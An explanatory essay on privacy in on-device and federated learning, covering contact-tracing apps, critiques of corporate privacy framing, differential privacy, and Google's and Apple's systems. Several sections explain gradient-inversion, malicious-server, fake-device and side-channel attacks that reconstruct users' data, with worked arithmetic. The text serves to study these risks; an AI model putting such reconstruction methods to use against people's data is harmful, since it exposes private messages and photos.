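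This is a thought experiment, and Veale does not suggest that Apple has done anything like it. But it separates access from use more clearly than the Mastercard case. No record leaves the phone in a form that anyone could tie to the phone's owner, yet the people at the listed premises are still in danger. Veale ends by asking what, if anything, is wrong with analysing people's behaviour and intervening in it "in total confidence", a question he thinks privacy law has avoided.

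An operator also decides who else may use the devices. After the UK voted to leave the European Union, its government wanted an iPhone app that could scan the passports of EU citizens who were registering to stay. The iPhone had the necessary hardware, but Apple reserved this use of it for its own software, even after ministers visited California. The government told people to borrow a friend's Android phone. Veale adds that Apple has a similar monopoly on artificial intelligence that works across all the messages and media on an iPhone, because only Apple's software can access them.

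### Contact tracing in 2020

The largest test of this kind of control came with COVID-19, when health authorities wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone infectious. In the usual design, each phone broadcasts a random code over Bluetooth, changes it every 10 to 20 minutes, and keeps a list of the codes it receives from nearby phones. When the owner tests positive, a centralised system uploads the codes her phone has received, and the health authority works out whom to warn. A decentralised system uploads only the codes her phone has sent. Every other phone checks these against its own list and warns its owner if there is a match, so the authority never learns who met whom.

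Veale and other academics designed a decentralised protocol called DP-3T. On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced a joint system based on it. Apple normally stops apps from using Bluetooth when they are off the screen, partly to prevent companies from tracking people covertly, but it made an exception for health authorities' apps that used the joint system. *Sovereignty, Privacy and Contact Tracing Protocols* (Veale, 2020) explains that Apple and Google deliberately gave these apps no way to obtain the list of codes a phone had received. A government could still build a centralised app, but iPhone owners would have to walk around with it open on an unlocked phone.

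The UK began trials of a centralised contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight in early May, after Apple had refused repeated requests from health ministers for wider access to Bluetooth. *Apps, Politics, and Power* (Edwards, 2020) reports that an official admitted the app could detect only 4 per cent of Apple phones. The government abandoned it on 18 June, having spent about £11.8 million, and in September launched a replacement that used the companies' system. Germany, Italy and Denmark also dropped centralised plans, while France kept its own. Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary, called Apple "intransigent". Chatham House, a London think tank, concluded that two unelected companies had imposed a policy on an elected government by withholding technology it needed.

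Apple and Google argued that giving in would set a precedent for governments that wanted to track their populations. They had some reason for concern even in the UK, where leaked advice suggested that ministers might gain the power to identify people in the supposedly anonymous data. Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* defended the companies' design as the obvious one for anyone who also had to operate in authoritarian countries.

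The companies held no list of who had met whom, but they decided what health authorities around the world could find out. By December 2020, at least 65 official national or regional apps had adopted the DP-3T approach, according to *Enabling privacy-preserving COVID-19 proximity tracing globally and protecting citizens from surveillance overreach*, UCL's own account of Veale's influence. In *Blind-sided by privacy* (2020), the philosopher Tamar Sharon noted that many privacy experts had applauded. She thought they had focused so closely on where the data went that they missed two technology companies becoming makers of health policy. Veale, who had helped to design the protection, largely agreed. He wrote that his group had built a tool that preserved confidentiality, but that "this does not mean it doesn't wield power".

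Decentralised storage of contact-tracing warnings left open how other people would use them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, asked whether employers, shopping centres or stadiums could make people install the app and show its notifications at the door. A warning that exists only on one phone gives its owner little protection if her boss can demand to see it. Edwards drafted a bill to forbid this, but the government declined to take it up.

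The episode is good evidence that a company can govern through devices without holding the data. It is much weaker evidence of surveillance, because Apple and Google used their control to stop others from collecting data, and no model learned anything from people's contacts. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a privacy researcher whom Sharon cites, objected that the companies had still built a dormant capacity for mass surveillance into the operating system and could convert it to central tracing in a future update.

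### Who decides what privacy means

Sharon blamed the experts' narrow attention to privacy. Van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025), in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*, argue that the idea of privacy had itself become too narrow and that large technology companies helped to narrow it. They distinguish four places where privacy can fail: in training a model, in running it, in the choice of technique, and in the purpose of the project. Companies, they argue, put nearly all their effort into the first three, which pose mathematical problems whose solutions a company can demonstrate. The fourth raises the question of whether anyone should build the system at all, which is harder to answer and might threaten the business.

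In their view, the field therefore protects secrecy and calls it privacy. It would count a leak of an unknown patient's blood type as a failure even if nobody could realistically trace it to him, but it might pass a system that correctly labelled a particular woman as pregnant when she had not told anyone. They would rather have researchers judge each project by the harm it could do to the people whose data it uses.

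Unlike many critics, van Daalen and colleagues think that researchers exaggerate the danger of leaks. Studies of attacks often assume an attacker with almost unlimited resources. One paper condemned a technique because an attacker could guess a sensitive yes-or-no fact with about 60 per cent accuracy, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Van Daalen and colleagues could accept most of what the defenders say about cryptography and still object to what the companies build with it.

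Their evidence that companies shaped the field is weaker than their account of its blind spot. They cite studies finding that the largest technology companies fund a large proportion of academics in artificial intelligence. Funding gives a company the chance to steer research, but the studies don't show which findings would have been different without the money. In a more specific example, Google's researchers redefined federated learning in 2024, which let the company keep the old name for its newer Gboard system.

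Van Daalen and colleagues also claim that Google indirectly accesses the contents of people's emails and messages through Gboard. If secure aggregation works, that is wrong, or at least very imprecise, because Google receives sums and a trained model. The claim confuses access with use and is easy for a defender of Google to attack, though the paper's main argument doesn't depend on it.

### Central collection or none at all

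Defenders of local processing can reply that critics compare it with an ideal world, when the real alternative is a company that collects everything. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, made this point about RAPPOR, a Google system in which each copy of the Chrome browser added noise to its reports before sending them. Access Now judged that without RAPPOR, Chrome would probably have sent the same statistics with no protection. Kearns and Roth, by contrast, thought that the early uses of differential privacy brought in data that the companies had not been gathering. Both views can be right, because a company that had not yet collected some data may have been about to collect it without protection. Outsiders usually cannot tell what the company would otherwise have done.

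Local processing sometimes replaces central collection. Google had stored location records centrally, so moving them to phones was plainly an improvement. Typed text is different. Veale notes that a keyboard that sent everything to its maker would work like the key-loggers criminals use to steal passwords, and no large company could easily defend that. Without local processing, companies would probably have learned from much less of what people type. Where that is so, local processing has increased what the operator knows about its users as a population.

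The reply does not address the critics' point about use. Even where the lender would otherwise have collected the data centrally, moving its model onto the phones changes who can read a borrower's history but does not change the advertisement.

### The benefits of knowing about populations

Learning about groups can also help the people in them, and contact tracing is an example. *Contact Tracing in the Real World* (2020), an April post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, explained why the planned UK app would ask for the first three characters of a user's postcode. Health authorities needed to tell the army where to build field hospitals and to plan shipments of scarce protective equipment. The public health professionals whom Chatham House interviewed all thought that central data were essential for epidemiology, for example to spot outbreaks early. On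 their account, the companies' protection against data access harmed the public by worsening information about the epidemic.

The decentralised app still prevented about 594,000 cases in England and Wales by the end of 2020, according to an analysis that UCL cites. Van Daalen and colleagues mention hospitals that train diagnostic models together without pooling patients' records. Yew and colleagues acknowledge public-interest uses of the cryptography they criticise, such as a study of wages in Boston.

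A critic who objected to all learning from populations would have to object to these as well. Yew and colleagues don't object to all such learning, and neither does Veale, who ends by asking who benefits from such systems. The remaining complaint is about who decides what is learned. In 2020 the UK's health authority wanted a map of outbreaks, and two companies decided against it. Apple decided on its own to learn what people photograph. The people who produced the data had little say in either case beyond a switch in a settings menu.

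### Capability and evidence

The critics' most alarming examples describe possible harms and don't prove that on-device learning has caused any. Nobody has caught a platform operator mapping gay bars. Yew and colleagues' insurers are hypothetical, Hoepman's surveillance function was dormant, and Chatham House raised only a theoretical possibility that Apple and Google might one day make money from maps of people's contacts. The companies also have strong reasons to avoid such abuses, since a scandal would drive away customers and invite regulation.

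Still, operators have used this control, and governments have made them use it. Veale lists several cases in which Apple removed apps under official pressure: software for getting round censorship in China, a tactical voting app made by Alexei Navalny's movement in Russia, and, in late 2025, an American app that warned people about immigration officers. These cases concerned which apps may run on phones, not learning from people's behaviour. But an operator that gives in to a government on apps might also give in on learning from behaviour, which is why Veale's imagined city has a repressive government.

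The lack of known abuses is also less reassuring because, as Google's researchers concede, outsiders had little means of looking for them until recently. Google's newer Gboard system has a public log, so if Google used the system to count visits to LGBT venues, anyone who read the log could find out. But the log would not stop Google from running such a program, since Google also writes the policies that determine which programs may run.

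## Whether the operator can reconstruct one person's data

Keeping raw data on the phone achieves little if the operator can work the data out from what the phone sends, which researchers call reconstruction. Reconstruction would therefore weaken the defenders' argument, but the critics' argument about use does not depend on it. Researchers have tried reconstruction on single updates, on totals from many phones and on finished models, and the results vary considerably with which of these the attacker has and whether the server follows the rules.

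### Why an update can reveal its input

Training starts from a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The phone then shifts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Consider a single neuron that reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂. It multiplies each by a weight and adds one more parameter, called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

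Let g be the rate at which the error changes as z rises. Raising w₁ a little raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. Likewise, the gradient for w₂ is g × x₂, and the gradient for b is g. If the input is (2, 5) and g is 0.5, the weight gradients are (1.0, 2.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. A server that receives these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the private input, (2, 5). The same division works for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

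Averaging mixes the examples together. If the phone also trains on a second example, (4, 1), for which g is 0.3, that example adds (1.2, 0.3) to the weight gradients and 0.3 to the bias gradient, so the totals are (2.2, 2.8) and 0.8. The division now gives (2.75, 3.5), a blend of 62.5 per cent of the first example and 37.5 per cent of the second, in proportion to their values of g. With thousands of examples from hundreds of people, the server could learn very little about any one person from the blend alone.

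But a model has many neurons, and they don't all respond to the same examples. In a common design, a neuron whose z is negative outputs zero, and the example that produced it adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in a batch activates a neuron, the division returns that example exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can then use each recovered example to recover others. Suppose one neuron responds only to the first example and another responds to both. The server recovers (2, 5) from the first neuron, runs it through its own copy of the model, and calculates that this example added (1.0, 2.5) and 0.5 to the second neuron's totals. Subtracting these leaves (1.2, 0.3) and 0.3, and dividing gives the second example, (4, 1).

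With this method, a server that only looked at one update recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the network had two layers and random starting weights, its first layer was of the vulnerable kind, and the client took a single training step before sending its update.

### How far this carries over to real systems

Phones in real systems usually take several training steps before sending an update. The update then combines gradients from several slightly different versions of the model, and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) describes reconstruction as significantly harder in that case.

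Modern image models also resist reconstruction better than small ones. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied the most common attack, in which the attacker invents an image, computes the update it would have produced, and adjusts the image until that update matches the real one. They concluded that this attack is unlikely to succeed against modern, well-optimised image models, even when the client trained on one image. This doesn't contradict Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, who used a different method on a much simpler network. Valadi and colleagues excluded servers that tamper with the model and attackers who already know roughly what the images look like, and they left open whether the finding holds for other kinds of data.

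The question arose in practice when two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that the models they exchanged might allow someone to reconstruct patients' information, and the project was not extended. Exaggerating the risk can also harm patients if it stops projects that could improve their care.

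### The Gboard studies

The adjusting method works badly on text, because an attacker can't turn one word into another through a series of slight changes. But a next-word model is vulnerable in another way, because the correct answers it trains on are the words its user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) exploited this weakness in Google's keyboard, Gboard. They extracted the next-word model from the app and trained it on a public collection of American text messages, as a phone would, to simulate the updates Google's server would receive.

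The model had a dictionary of 9,502 words, and its last layer had one bias for each. For a single training step, the gradient of a word's bias comes to:

the number of times the model expected the word − the number of times the user typed it

Suppose someone types 100 words, including "divorce" once, and the model gave "divorce" a probability of 0.0001 at each point. The expected count of "divorce" is 0.01, so its gradient is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. A word the user never typed has a small positive gradient, so the server only has to list the words with negative gradients. It may miss a word such as "the", which the model already predicts often, but such words reveal little.

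In one demonstration, Suliman and Leith trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private", and the biases of exactly those six words moved in the opposite direction from all the others. They then tried sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of typed words that the attack finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The score stayed high whatever the number of sentences, and extra passes over the data or smaller batches made little difference. The model's dictionary limited the attack, which can't recover words outside it.

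To put the words in order, the attacker uses the updated model, which has just been trained to predict this person's sentences. Starting from each recovered word, the attacker has the model generate the most likely continuation using the other recovered words, then keeps the sentences that are much more probable under the updated model than under the old one. The reconstructions improved with more local training, in tests of up to 1,000 passes over the data. After a single pass, the attack still sometimes produced good sentences if the attacker first exaggerated the change in the model.

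Suliman and Leith did not intercept updates from anyone's phone, and their attack assumes that the server can see one phone's update on its own. They noted that the attack recovers any word outside the dictionary, such as an unusual name, only as a blank. A list of someone's words can be sensitive even without names, as "divorce" and "lawyer" would be.

Google has since changed the system. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's work to bring secure aggregation to the keyboard, which had not used it in 2022, according to Suliman and Leith. Suliman, Leith and Halimi therefore simulated an attacker who sees only the phones' combined result in a follow-up paper, *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*. Each simulated phone trained on 64 sentences from the Stack Exchange websites. When the model's last layer had biases,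 combining the phones' results seemed to give no extra protection against word recovery. Without the biases, the attack became less effective as more phones took part.

A rare word can still stand out when many phones are combined, because the formula then gives the number of times the model expected the word from the whole group minus the number of times the group typed it. But the server learns only that someone in the group typed "divorce". Combining the phones therefore has some benefit, since hiding who typed a word is most of what secure aggregation is for.

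Suliman and colleagues also intercepted the traffic from a Pixel phone and found that Gboard reported its federated learning activity to Google along with device identifiers. Another request, which Google's server answers by assigning the phone to a training group, carried credentials tied to the owner's Google account. One of the defenders' main points is that federated learning for phones is supposed to work without client identifiers, but here the larger system around the training protocol had them. The researchers did not show that Google had used the identifiers to single anyone out, only that it had the means to do so.

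### Servers that break the rules

The attackers described so far follow the protocol and only inspect what they receive. Security researchers call such a server "honest but curious", and it is a fair model of a nosy employee or a thief with access to the logs. A malicious server changes the process to extract more information.

One way is to alter the model. In *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), Diana, Nusser and colleagues had the server repeatedly send a client the same model, moving one neuron's bias slightly each time to change which examples activate that neuron. If the neuron responds to one example in the first round and to that example plus another in the next, the difference between the two updates isolates the new example. The attack recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples perfectly, but it needs many rounds with the same client and the same data, and a phone may take part in a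 given task only once. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi avoided the need for repeated rounds by choosing all the biases in advance. They recovered more than 90 per cent of batches of several hundred examples from a single round, again on their small network.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes active attacks, in which the operator tampers with the training process, as more accurate than passive ones but typically easier for clients to detect. Detectability is a useful safeguard for a hospital that runs its own software, but on a phone, the software that would do the checking usually comes from the operator.

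The other way is to enrol fake devices. If a round includes one real phone and 999 fakes that all report zero, the total is the real phone's update. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, argued that an operator who can't be trusted with people's data can't be trusted not to do this either. That argument is hard to answer if the operator is the threat, but less convincing if the threat is an outsider or a single employee, because creating a thousand fake phones takes much more access than reading a log.

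### What other participants and finished models reveal

Every phone in a round receives the shared model, so a participant could be the attacker instead of the operator. A participant who has the model from before and after a round can subtract one from the other and remove their own contribution to get the average of everyone else's. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to recover other people's sentences word for word.

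The attack collected the words that appear in the averaged gradient, built likely sentences from them, and checked whether each sentence's own gradient was present in the average. It then subtracted the confirmed sentences and searched again. In one test with 128 sentences from four clients, the first pass found 51 and seven more passes found another 49, with no false ones. The attack recovered every sentence in some smaller tests and up to 80.2 per cent in much larger groups, where earlier attacks found no exact sentences. Success fell as the group grew, to about 43 per cent with 512 short sentences and towards zero beyond that. Longer passages also caused mistakes, and in one test a third of the recovered sentences were wrong.

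A Gboard training round has involved about 6,500 phones. If each phone contributed only ten sentences, the average would cover 65,000 sentences. This attack already missed more than half of the sentences when the average covered 512, so another keyboard user seems unlikely to be able to steal individual sentences this way. A few hospitals or banks that train a language model together are much more exposed.

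Someone who has only the finished model can still attempt membership inference or extraction. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data were in the training set, usually by checking whether the model assigns a text a higher probability than expected for text it was not trained on. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce text it has memorised. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names and contact details, and some appeared in only one training document.

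GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the largest models that Google has trained with its new Gboard system have about 10 million, and larger models memorise more. The best recent evidence on membership inference comes from *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on models of 10 million to one billion parameters. In practical conditions, the attack ranked a text from the training set above one from outside it less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is weak evidence about any one person, but it is an average, and a person with very unusual data may be easier to detect.

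### Secure aggregation against these attacks

Secure aggregation stops the simplest attack by showing the server only the sum of many phones' updates. A server that follows the protocol never receives one phone's gradients, so it can't do the division on them. It also lacks the single update that the 2022 Gboard attack started from.

Secure aggregation does not hide what the sum contains. Rare words can appear in it, as they did in the second Gboard study, and a finished model can memorise text however the operator computed it. A malicious server can also design the model so that individual examples can be recovered from the sum. Suliman and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that recovered up to 80 per cent of the data from groups of up to 100 clients.

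They also list what users must take on trust. The server must follow the protocol and use a model that nobody designed to leak data. Whoever distributes the cryptographic keys, typically the operator, must do so honestly. The round must include enough real people, and the software must have no way to bypass the aggregation. They then ask why, if users must trust the operator this much, federated learning is better than uploading the raw data to a server that promises to delete them after training. Part of the answer is that secure aggregation prevents the operator from looking at one person's data by accident or on impulse. Cheating would take deliberate effort and probably several people's help.

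### Differential privacy and Google's published budgets

Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether Anna's phone contributed, and an attacker who can't tell whether it did can hardly reconstruct her messages from the model. It is the only one of these defences that protects against attacks on finished models, and it also works against other participants if the server adds noise before sending out each new model. Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced the number of sentences their attack recovered from 100 to none. Capping the size of each contribution without adding noise made no difference.

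According to Google Research, formal guarantees for Gboard's language models date from 2022. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google's researchers announced that all the keyboard's neural next-word models had them and that every future launch would need them. For the newer models, Daly and colleagues give the budget as a related quantity, ρ (rho), which is easier to add up over thousands of training rounds. The standard conversion is:

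ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

In the table, δ, the small chance that the limit fails, is one in ten billion. The last row shows how often the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, could correctly guess whether a given phone took part. It assumes bell-curve noise, the usual kind in this sort of training.

| | English model in use before | Model from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
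| ε | about 8.3 | about 4.7 |
| Best attacker's average success | about 71% | about 63% |

An epsilon of 4.7 is a respectable guarantee for a keyboard, although in the worst case it lets an attacker multiply the odds that a suspicion is true by about 100, enough to raise it from 50 per cent to 99. The noise makes that case very rare. On average the attacker does only somewhat better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and reconstructing a whole sentence is much harder.

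The privacy budget applies to only one phone and one trained model, so a person who uses two phones, or whose phone helps train several models, has less protection. If ten relatives all type the same address, their contributions add up, and the guarantee no longer rules out that someone could become nearly certain the address was in the data.

The larger gap is that in Gboard's older system the server added the noise, so the 2022 attack on single updates would have worked just as well. Suliman and Leith also tested noise that the phone adds itself. It made the attack list about 600 words when only about 300 were real, but the real words had the largest changes, so the attacker could discard the rest. When the phone added noise at each training step, the attack worked nearly as well as before at all but the highest noise levels. Adding enough noise once, to the finished update, did defeat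 the attack, but it also ruined the model. The attack needs only the sign and rough size of each change, which may be why it survives noise that defeats the exact matching of Shrikanth and colleagues.

### Confidential Federated Computations

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's answer to the problem of the trusted server. The design, which underlies the newer Gboard system, moves the addition of noise into a trusted execution environment, where Google can't secretly leave it out. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) claim that any outsider can verify that the operator of a sister system never sees the raw data and that every released result has differential privacy.

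An operator could try to cancel out the noise by running the same analysis many times with fresh noise and averaging the results. It could also run the analysis once with Anna's data and once without, and compare the two. So the service that holds the decryption keys counts how often each program has used the data and refuses access beyond the limit. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a training program releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier, because repeating an earlier round would release a second noisy copy of a model that Google already has.

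Fake devices also become much less useful for isolating one person's data. If 999 fakes report zero, the sealed program still adds the full noise, which is large enough to hide any single phone. This improves on secure aggregation, where the same trick exposes the target completely.

Users no longer have to trust Google's server, but they do have to trust the makers of its processors, AMD and Intel. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware has a flaw and somebody on the operator's side exploits it. This is reassuring against outsiders and single employees, but if the operator itself is the adversary, the second condition is already met and only the hardware protects the user. The 2024 design's threat model excluded physical tampering, processor flaws and side channels.

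*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google staff, examines how an insider could use side channels to get round the noise in the company's own system. Several sealed processors share the counting and send each other encrypted partial tallies. The insider can't read a tally but can see how long it is. Suppose the insider fills one processor with data from one real phone and many fake phones that report only Android users of five known apps. The processor's message is 190 bytes long if the real phone reports an entry already on the list, and 217 bytes if it reports a new one, such as an iPhone user of Reddit. The team fixed this by adding padding of random length. They also worked out a fix for a similar leak through memory use, but four other side channels, including the timing of messages and the pattern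 of memory access, remain open research problems.

Outsiders can't check the phone the way they can check the server's programs. Eichner and colleagues publish the code that encrypts and uploads the data, but it runs inside apps that may be proprietary, and most phones have no way to prove what such an app is doing. Gboard handles every keystroke before any of these protections apply, so its users have to trust Google's software whatever happens on the server.

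For statistics, Google has begun to combine cryptographic masking with sealed processors. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe a system for Android's safety features in which phones mask their reports cryptographically before a sealed processor adds them up. They expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, but in this design a broken processor would still not expose anyone's report. Gboard's training has no such second layer. Its sealed processor has to decrypt each person's text to train on it, so a serious hardware flaw could expose the text itself, whereas the older system would have exposed a model update.

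## What the operator can learn from totals alone

Even if every defence works and nobody can work back from a result to one person's data, the operator still has the results. It can use them to learn facts about a group without identifying any one person, which is called aggregate inference. Differential privacy doesn't try to stop this, because its purpose is to let analysts learn about populations safely.

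### The smoker who took no part

Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that analyses a database of patients and finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may then raise his premium. He may also hear of the finding and join a programme to help him quit. In both cases people know more about him than they did before. But Dwork and Roth hold that the study did not leak his information, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion with or without his record.

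*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* describes differential privacy as a promise that a person will not be affected by allowing the use of her data. The promise only compares a study that includes her with the same study without her, not with a world in which nobody ran the study.

Turning off "Improve for everyone" in Gboard stops one phone from contributing, but Google can still draw conclusions about people like its owner from the phones that remain. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's opting out has little effect on the results, and the stronger the guarantee, the smaller the effect. One refusal also makes little difference to any large survey, but people who turn off data sharing on their phones may well expect it to do more.

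Dwork and Roth's definition is sensible for science. If every discovery that hurt someone counted as a breach of privacy, the finding about smoking would have violated the privacy of every smoker. But the definition doesn't settle whether the insurer should be free to raise the premium.

Facts about a group can also reveal much about one of its members. Dwork and Roth imagine a clinic that publishes the complaints it treated on one day. If the list is short, a neighbour who saw someone go in can make a good guess at the diagnosis without matching any record to a name. Adding noise would obscure such a short list, but it hardly changes a result about a large group. If totals from many phones showed that 95 per cent of people who use two particular apps have diabetes, anyone who knew that Anna used both would learn a lot about her health, even if her phone had sent nothing.

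### One question to a million phones

Randomised response, in which each phone adds its own noise, shows how much an operator can learn from unreliable answers. Suppose the operator wants to know how many people gamble on their phones late at night. Each phone holds the true answer, yes or no. With ε = 1, the phone reports the true answer with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and the opposite with probability 0.269. The first probability is e times the second, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

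Suppose that 30,000 of a million owners, or 3 per cent, gamble at night. On average, the operator receives:

- 30,000 × 0.731, or about 21,932, "yes" reports from gamblers
- 970,000 × 0.269, or about 260,873, "yes" reports from everyone else

Together that makes 282,805, and more than nine in ten of them are false. But the operator knows how often the program reverses an answer. If nobody gambled, it would expect 268,941 "yes" reports, and each real gambler adds 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 to that figure on average. So it can calculate:

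(282,805 − 268,941) / 0.462 ≈ 30,000

The number of "yes" reports will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 443. Dividing this by 0.462 gives a standard error of about 960 people in the estimate. The 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far on each side, or 0.19 percentage points, so the operator can be fairly sure that between 2.8 and 3.2 per cent of owners gamble at night.

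The operator learns far less about any one owner than about the group. Before seeing a report, it should estimate a 3 per cent chance that a given owner gambles. After a "yes" from her phone, the chance is 21,932 out of 282,805, or about 8 per cent. An employer who obtained that report and accused her of gambling would have about a 92 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Groups of two hundred

The error of 960 people depends on how many phones the operator asked and barely on how many people share the habit. If only 200 of the million gamble at night, the estimate could easily be 1,100 or −700, so the operator can't tell that the group exists.

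If the operator instead uses secure aggregation and adds noise once, to the total, the standard method at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The operator then sees a figure within 3 of the true 200 in 95 per cent of cases. Both systems could truthfully advertise an epsilon of 1, but the one with secure aggregation measures the group nearly 700 times more precisely.

An operator that relies on noise from each phone can get a sharper total by raising epsilon, but only by exposing individuals:

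| Epsilon (each phone adds noise) | Chance that a report is true | What a "yes" does to a 3% suspicion | Error in the total from a million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | raises it to 8% | 960 people |
| 4 | 98.2% | raises it to 63% | 138 people |
| 10 | 99.995% | raises it to 99.9% | 7 people |

With local noise, the operator has to choose between hiding individuals and seeing small groups. Secure aggregation lets it do both, which is good for accuracy and for privacy in the ordinary sense. But this means that better protection for individuals can also let the operator see small groups that local noise would have hidden.

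Even with local noise, the operator can sometimes find a small group by asking fewer phones. If all 200 gamblers live in one town and the operator asks only the town's 10,000 phones, the error falls to about 96 people and the group starts to become detectable. The operator could also ask the same million phones every week. If each phone added fresh noise, the average of 100 weekly estimates would have the same error of about 96. By then, the combined epsilon for each owner would have risen to 100, which gives effectively no protection. Dwork and Roth state as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy.

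Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals, not groups. With ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For two people the limit is e², or about 7.4, and for 200 people it is e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. If one of the 200 opts out, the total drops to 199 and the operator can still see the group as clearly as before.

A small minority can lose out whether or not the operator can see it in the totals. A group that the operator can't see is safe from an operator, or a government behind it, that means harm, but a product that learns from totals will also fail to learn the group's words, places and habits. Differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups by design, and lecture slides from the University of Washington list how to avoid excluding minorities among its open challenges and call it a very hard problem.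 A group that the operator can see may get a better keyboard, or it may end up on something like Veale's imagined list of a city's LGBT venues. The operator determines which of these happens when it decides what to ask, which phones to ask, and who adds the noise, and epsilon does not.

### Apple's map of what people photograph

Apple has changed its method in this way. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes Apple's earlier system, from 2017, in which each device added its own noise before reporting on activity such as typing and web browsing. Apple ran this system across hundreds of millions of users. But for Iconic Scenes, its project on what people photograph and where, Apple found that this much noise hid all but the strongest signals.

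Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the replacement. If the owner has agreed to share analytics and lets the phone attach precise locations to photos, the phone picks one photo at random from the hundreds or thousands in the library. It pairs the photo's location with one of the labels the on-device model gave the photo, for example Central Park and "person". It writes the pair as a long row of zeros with a single 1 in the pair's position, then flips some of the digits at random.

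The phone next splits the row into two halves that are meaningless on their own. If numbers wrap round at 100, for example, it can split a 1 into 64 and 37, which add up to 101 and so to 1. It encrypts each half for a different server. Each server adds up the halves it receives from many phones, and the two publish their totals only if enough phones have taken part. Adding the two totals gives the noisy counts. Nobody sees one phone's row as long as no single organisation holds the keys to both servers. Each server also adds its own noise, so users don't have to trust either one.

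By 2023 Apple had used groups of 150,000 phones to measure how often people photographed 4.5 million combinations of place and subject, covering 1.5 million places and 100 categories. It uses these counts to choose album covers and to rank photos and places on a map. Apple also hopes to notice, for example, a new dog park near the Golden Gate Bridge or people photographing the ice rink in Central Park in winter.

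Apple built a detailed picture of what people photograph around the world from a single random photo per phone, without revealing any individual's holiday in the results. It added the extra noise on the servers partly to avoid having to discard results from smaller populations. In a photo album, this helps people who live far from famous landmarks, but the method is general and can also be used to learn what a small number of people do in a remote place.

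Apple's formal guarantee covered one set of counts at a time. In the same article, the company listed adding up the privacy loss across several sets as a next step. Until it does that, a user can't tell from the published guarantee how much privacy she loses by taking part in all of them.

### Synthetic emails as questions

Counting works when the possible answers are short, such as a category or an emoji. It is harder with emails, because hardly any two are the same. In 2025 Apple described a way round this for the features that summarise and rewrite text on its devices.

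Apple first has a language model write many synthetic emails without looking at any real ones. Apple's example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" It turns each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone computes embeddings for a few of the owner's recent emails, finds the closest synthetic one, and sends back only a noisy signal of which one it was. Apple learns which synthetic emails phones select most often. It can then write variations on those, such as the same invitation with soccer instead of tennis, and repeat the process.

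The method gives Apple a collection of synthetic emails that resemble its users' emails in subject and style, which it uses to test and improve its summaries. With each round, Apple can get a more accurate picture of what people write to each other. It can only find topics close to those in the synthetic emails, but it chooses which topics to include. If it included emails about redundancy or debt, it would learn roughly how common those subjects were compared with tennis. Apple does not mention doing this in its description of the method, and it has a good reason to want realistic emails for improving its summaries.

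Apple uses a simpler version for Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a typed description. It polls randomly chosen phones to check whether a particular fragment of a description has appeared on them, and each phone returns either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the proportion of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. Apple gives no epsilon for either method. "Hundreds" is easier for users to understand, but without an epsilon nobody outside the company can calculate how much one phone's signals reveal over a year.

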